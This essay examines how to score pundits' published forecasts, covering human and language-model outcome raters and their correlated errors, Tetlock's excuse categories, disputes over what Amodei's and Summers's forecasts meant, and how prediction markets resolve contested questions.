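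Nine people whom Armstrong recruited online gave 531 ratings of Kurzweil's predictions, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. Volunteers on a separate site, Youtopia, rated 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong had earlier rated ten randomly chosen statements and found five true to some extent and four false. Both groups covered nearly the whole list, so the gap of 12 percentage points in the share rated true comes mostly from differences between the graders. Kurzweil had given himself 94% or 86%, more than twice the share that either group rated true.

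The methods post, *Assessing Kurzweil*, explains that the two groups worked differently. Armstrong's recruits each rated the statements in a random order, so they couldn't choose the ones they felt strongly about. Youtopia's volunteers picked their own statements and could add a second opinion beside somebody else's rating, so some had presumably seen an earlier answer. They also weren't told to judge each statement separately from its neighbors.

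The volunteers all knew the predictions were Kurzweil's, and they had to interpret them as well as check them. Armstrong told them to decide for themselves what words like "routinely" meant, to consider how a reader in 1999 would have understood them, and to give no benefit of the doubt. He allowed Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011. These rules are sensible, but when two volunteers disagreed, nobody could tell whether they had different facts or different ideas of "routinely". A commenter on the results suggested that volunteers might not know about the latest technology, while Kurzweil might think it more widespread than it was. Either would produce a gap like the one Armstrong found.

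In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. 34 volunteers gave 3,078 ratings of 105 statements, and more than half of the ratings were an outright "false". With this many graders, he could measure disagreement on each statement by the standard deviation of its ratings, counting true as 1 and false as 5. The standard deviation is 0 when everyone agrees and 2 when half say true and half say false, and it averaged 0.97. Every volunteer who rated the prediction that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into people's eyes called it false. The volunteers disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, over whether computing was so widespread that a student lacking a computer was "rarely an issue".

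The volunteers did this work in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic had moved most meetings and lessons online. Kurzweil had predicted both changes for 2019. Armstrong had told his graders to judge 2019 and ignore current conditions. Similarly, any outcome rater should use everything learned since the deadline, but only to establish what was true at the deadline.

### Language models as outcome raters

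People are slow at this work. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that an expert with AI assistance took 13 minutes on average to check one clearly worded question. The researchers, who work at FutureSearch, built an automated system that used language models to write 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 about events due by the end of December, and to decide the answers in January 2026.

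Three copies of an agent based on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt, searched the web and decided each question. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also gave a verdict. When two of the three Gemini agents had agreed, its verdict matched theirs 74% of the time.

An expert then carefully resolved 100 random questions and found four errors. The system had marked one event as having happened when it had not, and made the opposite mistake on another. It should have annulled the other two questions, meaning withdrawn them from scoring, because the data they depended on were unavailable. It annulled only one of the three questions that needed it. The researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8% because the sample was small. About 71% of all the questions resolved as no, so a system that always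 answered "no" would have been right that often.

Most of the difficulties the researchers describe involve finding evidence. The agents struggled with long PDF documents and with websites that require filling in a form or search box. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list in a given period. The Gemini agents found no news of it and wrongly answered no. A lack of news would be good evidence that the US had not attacked Greenland, but few newspapers report every change to a sanctions list.

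Another question was whether the US transportation department had posted certain grants within a given period. The Gemini agent saw that the grants page had been updated in that period and didn't check further. The Claude agent sometimes found archived copies of the page from the right dates. With a different prompt, it recognized that it couldn't verify the answer.

Weaker models did much worse on questions that a system hadn't written for itself. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. For each question, all the models got the same web sources, ten at most. Each model matched Kalshi's official result about 82% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' stated confidence matched it on 93% of sports questions, 79% of politics questions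 and 58% of questions about companies.

In nearly all of Kota's examples of errors, the models wrongly answered no. When asked whether the actor Glen Powell had hosted an episode of *Saturday Night Live*, all three said no because he wasn't in the articles they had. When asked whether the S&P 500 had closed above a certain level, they had only old forecasts and took the lack of a recorded price as evidence that it had not. The correction for rater error does not account for errors that fall in one direction like this.

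### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Schnurr's two graders, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, agreed on 89% of right-or-wrong verdicts. Putting 0.89 into the formula above gives a q of about 0.94, which would make either model a better rater than Lehner's experts. This estimate holds only if the models make their mistakes independently.

Kota's results show how far off the formula can be. When the DeepSeek model was wrong, Meta's model was also wrong 77% of the time. That figure and the two models' accuracy imply that they agreed on about 91% of the questions. The formula would then give an accuracy of 95%, but each model was right only about 82% of the time. The 89% agreement for *All-In* could also come from two graders that are right 94% of the time, or from two that are right 80% of the time and share most of their errors. Kota's models were probably more alike than Schnurr's graders because they saw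 identical sources. Schnurr's graders were also newer and stronger.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same answer when both were wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models missed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so models that misjudge the same claim always give the same wrong answer.

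Asking one model repeatedly is a weaker check still. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases, at least four-fifths of its answers were the same, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. In the FutureSearch system, changing the prompt revealed more disagreement than adding a copy of the same agent. The two Gemini agents with identical prompts disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the differently prompted agent on 100 or more.

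Disagreement between models is still a useful warning. Kota's three models were right on 88% of the questions when they were unanimous and on 58%, little better than chance, when they split. On the 47% of questions where they were unanimous and expressed high confidence, they were right 98% of the time.

Letting the models read one another's reasoning before giving a final answer didn't help. Accuracy was 76%. Kota attributes the drop to persuasive but mistaken arguments. However, the models changed only 88 answers after reading one another's arguments, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so most of the drop must have some other cause.

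Agreement with an official ruling has a similar weakness when the ruling is a matter of opinion. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) found in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* that the best models matched about 90% of final rulings on 259 disputed questions from the betting site Polymarket, but holders of a cryptocurrency token had decided those rulings by vote.

### Clear questions and pundits' claims

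The FutureSearch system's 95% accuracy applies to questions its designers had selected for being easy to resolve. The system drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Each question it kept had the top rating for clarity, and another agent had judged that a model could "very certainly" resolve it automatically. The prompt told the agents to be "extremely literal" in interpreting each question's written resolution criteria.

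A columnist's sentence has not been screened this way. Lehner's raters reached no verdict on a fifth of the events in documents written by professional analysts. Reading a sentence literally may also be wrong when its author never expected anyone to apply it as a rule. If a model grades a rewritten claim, an error in the rewriting carries over into the verdict.

Blinding is also harder, because a model that searches the web for a famous prediction will find opinions of it, perhaps including the forecaster's own. The safest input is the one Lehner's raters had, a plain past-tense statement of the event and its dates, without the speaker's name or the original quotation. Excluding pages that mention the speaker would also help, unless the event is about that person.

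The total number of "right" verdicts is a poor check on model graders. Schnurr's two models graded the same number of political predictions "right", which is some evidence against political bias in either one. But they could have disagreed about which predictions were right. When the models did disagree, Grok was more likely to grade a prediction "wrong", so a host's hit rate depends partly on which model does the grading.

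Anyone who uses models to judge commentary should therefore check some verdicts by hand, as the FutureSearch researchers did. Two people separately checking 200 claims, at 13 minutes per claim, would need about 87 hours in total, and probably more because the claims are vaguer. They should check both the claims on which the models split and a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because errors shared by all the models appear only there.

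## Settling disputes over what a forecast meant

Forecasters who learn that a prediction failed may object that they were almost right, that they were right but early, that an outside shock upset a sound forecast, or that the scorer misquoted them. They seldom dispute the facts. Some of these objections are valid, but forecasters make invalid ones just as sincerely, so a scorer needs a way to judge them that doesn't depend on who argues best.

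### Tetlock's list of defenses

During his long study of experts, Tetlock collected such objections by asking people, after their deadlines had passed, to explain what had happened. *Expert Political Judgment* sorts their answers into seven "belief system defenses."

| Defense | The expert's argument |
|---|---|
| Conditions not met | The "if" part of the prediction never came true |
| Outside shock | Something nobody could have foreseen upset a sound forecast |
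| Almost right | The event nearly happened |
| Off on timing | It hasn't happened yet, but it will |
| Hopelessly unpredictable | Politics is too chaotic for a miss to prove anything |
| The right mistake | Erring in the other direction would have been worse |
| Bad luck | Improbable things sometimes happen |

In 1988, some experts on the Soviet Union predicted that the Communist Party would stay in power. After 1991, they were especially likely to argue that the hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev that August had nearly succeeded, and would have if the plotters had been more resolute and less drunk. Experts who had expected Canada to break up could point to the 1995 referendum, in which Quebec rejected sovereignty by just over one percentage point.

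These are reasonable things to say about history, but Tetlock complained that experts mostly said them after being wrong. Someone who had correctly predicted that Canada would hold together could just as truthfully have said "I was almost wrong," but experts who were right had little reason to look for close calls. Hedgehogs relied on these defenses more than foxes did, which helps explain why hedgehogs changed their minds so little when events surprised them.

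A probability forecast already allows for several of these defenses. An 80% forecast should sometimes fail, so bad luck needs no special treatment if the forecaster has made enough forecasts. The same applies to outside shocks. Someone who forecast economic growth for 2020 at the end of 2019 could not have foreseen the pandemic, but nobody should put the chance of growth at 99%, partly because wars, epidemics and bank failures happen. Only the first defense, that the conditions were not met, normally justifies removing a forecast from the score, and only if the forecaster stated those conditions in advance.

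### Adjusting the scores

Tetlock nevertheless changed his scoring to address the hedgehogs' objections. He adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, since some experts had worked on less predictable countries. He also varied the penalties for different errors to accommodate the defense that a forecaster had made "the right mistake." For example, an analyst who puts the chance of war at 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.36 if there is no war, but only 0.18 if the scorer considers a false alarm half as bad as a missed war. He also rescored forecasts whose outcomes were in dispute.

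The most generous change, which he called a fuzzy-set adjustment, gives partial credit for forecasts that were nearly right or right but early. In effect, it moves the recorded outcome part of the way from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0. For example, two hypothetical forecasters might have put the chance of Quebec voting for sovereignty in 1995 at 0.9 and 0.1.

| Recorded outcome | Score for 0.9 | Score for 0.1 |
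|---|---|---|
| 0 (Quebec voted no) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 (a near miss) | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The near miss cuts the first forecaster's penalty by more than half. It should also increase the second forecaster's penalty, because if the vote was that close, she was overconfident. A scorer who gives credit only to forecasters who ask for it will favor those who complain.

Tetlock reports that the adjustments helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had made more extreme forecasts and offered more excuses for them. The adjustments narrowed the gap between the groups, but they nearly closed it only when he accepted the excuses on very generous terms, which he thought was too much to concede. I think he was right, because a scoring rule that discounts most misses can make almost any two groups look alike.

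None of these adjustments answers the complaint that the scorer misread the claim. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because within five years "deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard, marks this as missed. Its test was whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and its main evidence is that their number in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton predicted that machines would do the work better, and hospitals might keep hiring radiologists even if they did, so he could fairly say that the Ledger had graded a related but different claim. He would then have to show that the machines were better by 2021, which would be difficult. Two language models that weren't shown the verdict reached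 the same one, but they applied the Ledger's own test.

### Amodei and 90% of the code

A more tangled dispute began with a public interview that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave on March 10, 2025, and that the Council on Foreign Relations published. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) reprints his words from Business Insider. "I think we will be there in three to six months," Amodei said, "where AI is writing 90% of the code." He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially ..." of it.

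Amodei's prediction is far better than most by chief executives because it has a number and a deadline, which a strict reader would put at September 10, 2025. But it doesn't define "the code." The week he made it, Fortune (2025) reported that AI would be writing 90% of "all the code produced". Amodei had introduced the remark with "we are finding", which could mean that he was describing his own company. But he was talking about AI's effect on jobs, which suggests he meant the whole economy.

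Seven months later, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that some people thought the prediction was wrong, but that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei answered "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

The claim had narrowed from code in general to code at Anthropic and some of its customers, and then to code on many of Anthropic's teams. Independent graders used different versions of the claim.

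| Grader | Version graded | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, which asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude in September 2025 | All code | Failed, with a grade of F |
| Redwood Research, seven months after the forecast | Code at Anthropic | Probably false |
| Daring Fireball, in March 2026 | Lines written by then | Not exactly right, but close |
| AI Forecast Ledger, in 2026 | "AI writes 90% of code," dated 2025 | Missed |

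The most useful of these is Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, because it tested the reading that favors Amodei. Redwood, which works on AI safety, assumed for the sake of argument that he meant Anthropic alone. It still doubted that the company had reached 90%, and the article estimated that the share of merged code, meaning code accepted into the company's products and tools, was nearer 50%. If that is right, the forecast failed on both readings that its wording supports. By Amodei's account, the forecast was true of many teams, but what he said in March does not support that reading.

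He has a better case for having been right but early. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026, leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that AI wrote all of their code. Two months later Daring Fireball, a technology blog whose author had expected to laugh at the forecast on its anniversary, guessed that the true share of lines might well be above 90%. A forecast can be false on its deadline and still be much closer than its critics expected. The fairest record would give the verdict for September 2025 and, beside it, the date the event happened, if it has. The later date shouldn't change the verdict, because the short deadline made the forecast striking.

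Counting lines of code can also overstate AI's contribution. In a note on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, warned that AI code may be more than twice as long as human code that does the same job. AI may also produce a lot of low-stakes code that people would not otherwise have written, worth perhaps 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. Suppose that people write 10 of every 100 lines and AI writes 90, of which 60 are low-stakes code worth a tenth as much. Weighted by value, AI contributes the equivalent of 36 lines (30 + 6), or 78% of the total. If AI's code is also twice as long as it needs to be, its contribution falls to 18 and its share to 64%. A company could therefore meet a forecast's threshold if code is counted by lines but miss it if code is weighted by value.

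I think "writing 90% of the code" more naturally refers to lines of code than to the code's value, and a scorer who wants to measure value should say so before looking at the evidence. The 12-month claim is harder to score because "may" rules out so little. Critics have to ignore that word to call the claim false, while supporters who call it true are giving credit for a prediction that was never at risk of being wrong.

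### The case for following the letter

When graders and forecasters disagree like this, some people would settle it by writing detailed rules in advance and following them exactly. Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters read the same text and agree to let it decide their scores. If two of them read it carefully and interpret it differently, at least one will probably get a poor score through no fault of her own. The combined forecast will also be less useful, since the two were answering different questions.

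Rules also limit the damage a biased judge can do. If the judge is free to consider what the question was really about, anyone who knows the judge's politics has an advantage over somebody who knows only the subject. A reader who replied to David Manheim, a researcher who has written about both sides of the problem, said he felt much less comfortable using the betting site Polymarket after it, in his view, changed the criteria for its US election market. He thought the harm from uncertain rulings outweighed the benefit of sometimes getting a more sensible answer.

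Following a question's exact wording can produce absurd results. The prediction market Kalshi ran a contract on whether the US government would forgive student loan debt. The rules specified what counted as broad relief, but also required that the relief come by law or executive order. The Biden administration announced relief in 2022 by another route, so traders who had correctly predicted it lost their money. The usual defense of such rulings is that everyone could have read the rules beforehand. That is fair, but the public could no longer use the price to judge how likely debt relief was.

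### The case for following the intent

Manheim's *Systematizing Epistemics* begins its argument by comparing American accounting, which relies heavily on detailed rules, with the international system, which relies more on general principles such as consistency and good faith. If a company ended its financial year on December 18 to avoid reporting a big loss on December 23, it would plainly breach the principles, because its accounts would no longer represent its position. Under a system of rules, this would be a breach only if a rule already specified when financial years end, so each new trick requires a new rule, and companies lobby over the wording.

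He thinks that forecasters have put most of their effort into rules and left the principles unstated. Forecasters want clarity, but the people who read and pay for the forecasts want an answer to the question they had in mind. A dashboard of COVID-19 forecasts run by Good Judgment shows what can happen when these aims conflict. It asked how many cases would be "reported/estimated" by March 31, 2021, according to Johns Hopkins University. Testing was so limited early on that far more people had been infected than had tested positive. The forecasters' discussion drifted from the epidemic to whether reported or estimated cases would count.

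Manheim makes a similar complaint about question 1007 from the intelligence tournaments, on lethal confrontations in the South China Sea and the East China Sea. He confirms that the stabbing of a South Korean coast guard officer settled the question. Barbara Mellers, one of the leaders of the Good Judgment Project, said the result "just reflected the fact that life is very difficult to predict". Manheim disagrees because he thinks the wording didn't match the question's purpose of finding out whether China was becoming more aggressive.

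Under his principles, the text of a question should include its purpose wherever possible, and the judge should use that purpose to decide any case the wording leaves unclear. For example, if a data source shuts down and recommends a replacement, the judge should use the replacement, because the forecasters were predicting events in the world, not what a particular website would publish. He prefers the wording "the best published estimate" to "the number published by source X", though somebody may have to decide which estimate is best.

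In the replies, one reader pointed out that most of Manheim's principles, such as specifying the period and the method of resolution, amount to advice to write good rules. Manheim accepted that there was no decisive case for letting principles override rules. He then took the more modest position that intent should decide between interpretations only when the wording is ambiguous. On that view, the Kalshi traders would still lose.

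In a 2021 Metaculus contest, a question about a "Democratic majority" in the US Senate resolved as no because it specified "51 seats or more". The Democrats had won 50 seats and controlled the chamber through the vice president's casting vote, which most people would call a majority. The organizers had promised to put contested cases to at least three independent people who didn't know the researchers' hypotheses or who the participants were. Their opinions didn't change the answer.

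There is still no agreement on who decides whether the wording is clear. The same reader replied that a question he and its author found completely unambiguous had confused another forecaster. Manheim gives the example of a question about whether Congress will pass H.R. 2280, a bill on buying guns on behalf of other people. The question is clear, but it would resolve as no if Congress put the same text into a different bill. Changing the wording to "a bill such as H.R. 2280" avoids that problem, but someone then has to judge how much of the original a bill must contain.

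For published commentary, I find the case for intent stronger. Unlike the parties to a contract, a columnist has not agreed to any terms, so someone who rewrites her forecast years later has no right to hold her to a technicality they invented. Evidence of her intent should come from what she wrote or said at the time, including the surrounding sentences. Her explanation after the outcome is weak evidence, as Amodei's answers to Benioff show.

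### Staff, authors and arbiters

Either approach still needs someone to apply it. On Metaculus, only the staff can resolve questions, and the site's guidelines forbid giving that power to a question's author. Under the staff's standing policies, a question's written criteria outrank its background information. If a source has disappeared or become inadequate, the staff try to replace it with an equivalent one, unless the question forbids this. They sometimes clarify an open question, but are reluctant to do so if the change could hurt people who have already forecast. Complaints about unclear wording need stronger evidence if nobody raised them while the question was open, which discourages forecasters from complaining about an ambiguity only after they have lost.

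Since April 2023 Metaculus has had two ways of withdrawing a question from scoring. It marks a question "Ambiguous" when the facts are unclear, for example because news reports conflict, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not, or when an assumption behind the question has failed. The distinction is useful for old commentary too, since better evidence may one day settle a case of the first kind but not the second. Common sense can fill in some of what a question leaves unstated. A question about whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030 obviously excludes 1945. But when Metaculus asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, it turned out that the company already had, and the question had to go unscored.

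Manifold, a site where people bet play money, lets the author of each question decide its outcome. This makes questions quick to write, because the author doesn't have to foresee every case. In 2022 someone asked how much of a day would pass before a user pressed a red button that took down the front page of LessWrong, a discussion site. A bug let an unauthorized user press it within hours. A trader could have seen that the page was down and bet accordingly, then learned that the author didn't think this counted. The author eventually canceled the market and returned everyone's play money. A critic of Manifold argued that bets on such questions are mostly bets on the author's opinions, so the prices are a poor guide to the event.

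A chosen arbiter, such as the one who decided the cultured meat bet, works well when two people trust the same third person. A newspaper that wants to grade hundreds of commentators is unlikely to find someone they all trust.

### Resolution councils

In 2019 Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council to decide four kinds of questions that no written rule could settle. The first kind was counterfactual. For example, a forecaster in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program could teach itself to play the board game Othello at a superhuman level. The technology was almost certainly good enough by 2020, but if nobody had tried to build the program, a literal judge would mark the forecast wrong. Experts could instead judge whether someone would have succeeded by trying. The other kinds concerned whether results on two different tests were comparable,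 what a technical term covered, and evaluations such as how promising a line of research looked.

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was designed to have at least five members at first and perhaps twenty or more later. They would have a technical background in AI and come from different organizations and branches of the field. Members would publicly pledge to answer on a date fixed in advance, meet about once a quarter, and decide yes-or-no questions by majority vote, without having to give reasons. Each would spend about an hour screening a batch of questions and two hours deciding it, plus overhead. A project that wanted a ruling had to enter the exact wording of its question on the council's request form, and was told that its forecasters should see the same wording.

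A majority vote is less suited to disputes over meaning than to questions where voters make independent mistakes. If each of five voters is right 80% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But five machine-learning researchers may share a technical sense of "hard-coded domain knowledge" that the original forecaster didn't have in mind, and then they would all make the same mistake.

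Not requiring reasons seems to me the weakest part of the plan. It saved the members time and probably made them easier to recruit. But the organizers also wanted to add the verdicts to their AI Forecasting Dictionary to guide later cases. The next forecaster can't tell from a bare "yes" whether the council accepted a broad definition or found that the facts met a narrow one.

The organizers promised a public database of verdicts, but none of the council's decisions appears to be public now. Parts of its design are worth copying, though there is no record to show whether it worked.

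Metaculus still uses resolution councils in a different form, reserving them for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The council, which may be one person, is named in the question and chooses the answer that fits the question best. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may choose a replacement. Its description of the councils gives no voting rule and doesn't require reasons, and Metaculus publishes no list of council decisions alongside it, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the councils do.

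How council members are replaced matters for long-range forecasts. One published list of proposed AI questions would have a council estimate the world's yearly spending on training AI systems from 2024 to 2040, as a multiple of 2023 spending. A forecaster who answers that today is partly predicting the judgment of members who haven't been chosen yet.

### Votes by token holders

Polymarket sends its disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA, whose votes count in proportion to the tokens they stake. This is meant to avoid relying on any one company's honesty. Holders who vote with the minority lose a little of their stake, which gives them a reason to vote for whatever they expect the others to vote for. That is often but not always the truth. Voters can also have bets on the outcome.

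In March 2025 Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million traded, on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April. The token holders ruled that the two governments had reached an agreement, though they had not. One holder had cast about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of all the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its users' expectations but refused refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned. Ukraine and the United States signed a deal on April 30. The forecast of a deal before April was therefore early and should have been scored as wrong, but the people who had bet against it lost their money.

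The dispute over Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes was about what counts as a suit. Ukraine's president had worn military-style clothing since the Russian invasion in 2022, and people bet on whether he would be photographed in a suit before July 2025. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket with matching trousers. Several news organizations called it a suit, but others didn't, and the menswear writer Derek Guy thought it was in a sense both a suit and not a suit. By the time the token holders ruled in July that it was not a suit, people had traded more than $200 million on the question.

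Millions of people had seen pictures of what Zelensky wore, so the dispute was over whether it counted as a suit. Under Metaculus's categories, this would have been a strong candidate for annulment because the facts were clear but the question was not. Polymarket's rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, which can settle disagreements about events but not about what a word means. The question needed to define "suit" or name someone to decide whether the outfit qualified.

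The minerals ruling is stronger evidence against token votes than the suit ruling. Any panel might have split over whether the jacket counted as a suit, but a disinterested panel would have been unlikely to find a signed agreement where there was none. In disputes over commentary, a pundit's supporters could also buy tokens to sway the vote.

### A language model fixed in advance

A language model can be a better arbiter than a crowd of bettors if the scorer fixes everything about it beforehand, including its version, prompt, and permitted sources. It has no money on the outcome and can judge thousands of claims. Forecasters can also test it on hypothetical cases while a question is open. Someone betting on whether Zelensky would wear a suit could have described three outfits to the model and asked which were suits, to learn roughly how it would apply the word.

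The scorer has to tell the model what the forecast meant as well as what happened. For example, Claude gave Amodei an F. It is mildly reassuring that the model didn't favor the head of the company that built it, but The Information had described the forecast as being about "all code". A prompt about Anthropic's own code might have led to a different discussion, if not a different grade. The agents that Bosse and colleagues built applied written criteria literally, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well a model would choose between two meanings of "the code."

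The company that runs a fixed model may also withdraw it before a ten-year forecast comes due, and its replacement may give a different interpretation of the same word. If a lot of money or prestige depends on the ruling, people can publish web pages written to influence it. People should choose the interpretation, because the forecaster and her readers have to find it fair. I would then use a model to apply that interpretation and to flag claims for which several prompts give different answers.

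### A procedure for old and new claims

The best time to settle what a forecast meant is before anyone knows whether it came true. For a new claim, the scorer should publish the proposition as soon as possible, along with the original quotation, the deadline, the evidence that will count and the inferred probability. Amodei's forecast had at least three months to run, so there was time to ask him whether he meant Anthropic or everyone.

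The scorer should then invite a correction, as Tetlock planned to do in his 2015 challenge to pundits, and set a date before the outcome is known after which the reading is final. If an author replies in time that "the code" means her own company's code, the scorer can publicly adopt that reading, though a forecast about one company is less impressive than one about the world. If she doesn't answer, the published reading stands, and a complaint after the outcome needs evidence from the time of the forecast.

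For an old claim, the scorer should first check whether the readings that the original words support lead to different verdicts. Often they don't. If Redwood was right about Anthropic, Amodei's 90% forecast was false in September 2025 whichever code he meant, so the scorer doesn't need to settle which he meant.

When different readings of a forecast lead to different verdicts, a panel should choose between them without knowing the speaker or the result. Five or seven people are probably enough, with a range of political views if the subject is political. They should see the full passage with the names removed. Some facts about the speaker may have to stay, because "we are finding" means something different coming from the head of a software company than from a labor economist. Panelists who recognize the quotation should say so and drop out. The others should each write down a reading and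 a short reason before any discussion, and the scorer should publish the reasons. A forecaster who loses can then dispute a specific reason, and later panels can interpret similar wording the same way.

The scorer also needs to decide in advance how large a majority is enough to settle on a reading, say five out of seven. If the panel splits more evenly than that, and each reading is clear enough to check, the scorer should publish a score under each one rather than an average. If a forecast of 0.8 came true under one reading but not the other, the average Brier score would be 0.34, which neither reading could produce.

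A scorer should annul a claim only if no reading makes it checkable or if its assumptions failed, and should decide this as carefully as any other verdict. Suppose a commentator has made ten forecasts at 80%, and seven came true. Her Brier score is (7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64)/10, or 0.22. If she persuades the scorer to annul two of the three misses, it falls to (7 × 0.04 + 0.64)/8, or 0.115, and she seems almost twice as accurate. Nobody complains about the hits, so any vague ones still count. The panel should therefore review all the forecasts together, still without knowing which came true, and the scorer should publish every annulled claim and the reason for annulling it.

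## Scoring a record built from someone's published words

Once a panel has settled what a forecast meant, calculating its Brier score takes a few seconds. If the panel accepts more than one meaning, the scores can contradict each other. For example, Larry Summers claimed in 2015 that risks "tilt heavily" toward inflation below official targets, and readers for the pundit challenge interpreted this as a probability anywhere from 70% to 99%, centering on 85%.

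Whether he beats the superforecasters, who gave 72%, depends on which of those numbers he meant and whether inflation came in below target. Tetlock wrote that these forecasts could "now be evaluated against reality", but evaluating them also requires a specified country, measure of inflation and date.

### How long did Summers mean?

The rest of the essay helps establish the period the claim covers. Summers (2015), in *The case for expansion*, based the claim on government bond prices. He added that markets nowhere in the industrial world expected central banks to hit their 2% targets "in the foreseeable future". Even in the United States, where expected inflation was highest, markets implied barely 1.5% a year for the five years starting in 2020. Since he cited a figure for 2020 to 2025, he was probably thinking about the next ten years. Summers (2016), in *Secular Stagnation and Monetary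 Policy*, again described expected inflation as well below 2% "for the next ten years".

Other evidence supports a shorter period. Summers's larger theory, secular stagnation, holds that rich economies can't grow at satisfactory rates even when interest rates are very low. In *Constructive for the Fed to be Data Dependent*, Summers wrote that he would consider the theory overly alarmist if, over the next two years, the Fed raised rates significantly without slowing growth and inflation rose to 2%. A rewriter who wants a period between two and ten years might choose five.

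The Fed defines its inflation target by the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE). In FRED's *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a table on the St. Louis Fed's data site, the index is 97.477 for October 2015, 105.151 for October 2020 and 127.873 for October 2025. Over the first five years, average inflation was (105.151/97.477)^(1/5) − 1, or 1.5% a year. Over all ten years it was 2.75%. Summers was therefore right about the United States over five years but wrong over ten.

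| Forecast | Five years (below 2%) | Ten years (above 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Summers, read as 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Summers, read as 85% | 0.0225 | 0.7225 |
| Summers, read as 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |
| Superforecasters, 72% | 0.078 | 0.518 |

The average since October 2015 first reached 2% in July 2021, so he was right if the deadline was earlier than that and wrong if it was later, up to October 2025. The superforecasters would probably have given different probabilities for five years and ten years, so their 72% is a fair comparison in only one of the two columns.

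Those verdicts also depend on using an average. If Summers meant that inflation would stay below 2% throughout, he was wrong by February 2017, when prices were 2.2% higher than a year earlier.

The consumer price index, which newspapers usually quote, gives a different five-year answer if the period starts three months later. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that inflation averaged 2.0006% a year from January 2016 to January 2021, which is not below 2%. A ten-year proposition based on the same index and due in October 2025 would have had no final figure. The Bureau's *Consumer Price Index* has a gap for that month because the government's funding had lapsed, so the rewriter would have needed a rule for a missing month.

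These figures cover only the United States, but Summers wrote about the whole industrial world. He thought American inflation expectations were the highest, so a US test is a hard one for his claim to pass.

Summers could also object that the forecast was the bond market's rather than his. When Brad DeLong quoted the essay in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he inserted the word "saying" after "bond markets", so he evidently read the sentence as a report of what prices implied. But Summers warned that policymakers who ignored such signals risked serious error, and he wrote elsewhere in the essay that deflation was now a higher risk than inflation. That seems enough to count the forecast as his.

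What he wrote best supports the ten-year reading, under which the claim is wrong. A scorer should still publish both columns, because a single score that gave him partial credit for being right until 2021, as Tetlock's adjustments might, would hide the fact that the columns disagree.

### Hamilton's score

One claim can't show whether Summers is a good forecaster, so scorers need a way to combine many. Donaldson and colleagues subtracted the number of wrong predictions from the number of right ones, divided by the total, and multiplied by ten. This gives a score from −10 to 10. They called scores above 5 "the Good", scores from 0 to 5 "the Bad" and negative scores "the Ugly". Paul Krugman scored 8.2 by the same formula.

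The formula is easy to understand, but it counts a hedge as half a hit and half a miss. Nicholas Kristof of the *New York Times* got six predictions right and four wrong, and hedged two. Clarence Page of the *Chicago Tribune* got two right and one wrong, and hedged three. Both scored 1.7, although Page hedged half the time and Kristof only a sixth of the time.

This scoring rule also discourages commentators from hedging when they should. Someone who thinks an event is 55% likely expects 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 points for predicting it and nothing for hedging, so she does best by making a firm prediction whenever she leans slightly to one side. Saying "it could go either way" is useful when that is true and everyone else sounds sure, but it earns no points because the students wanted to deny points to people who avoid useful predictions.

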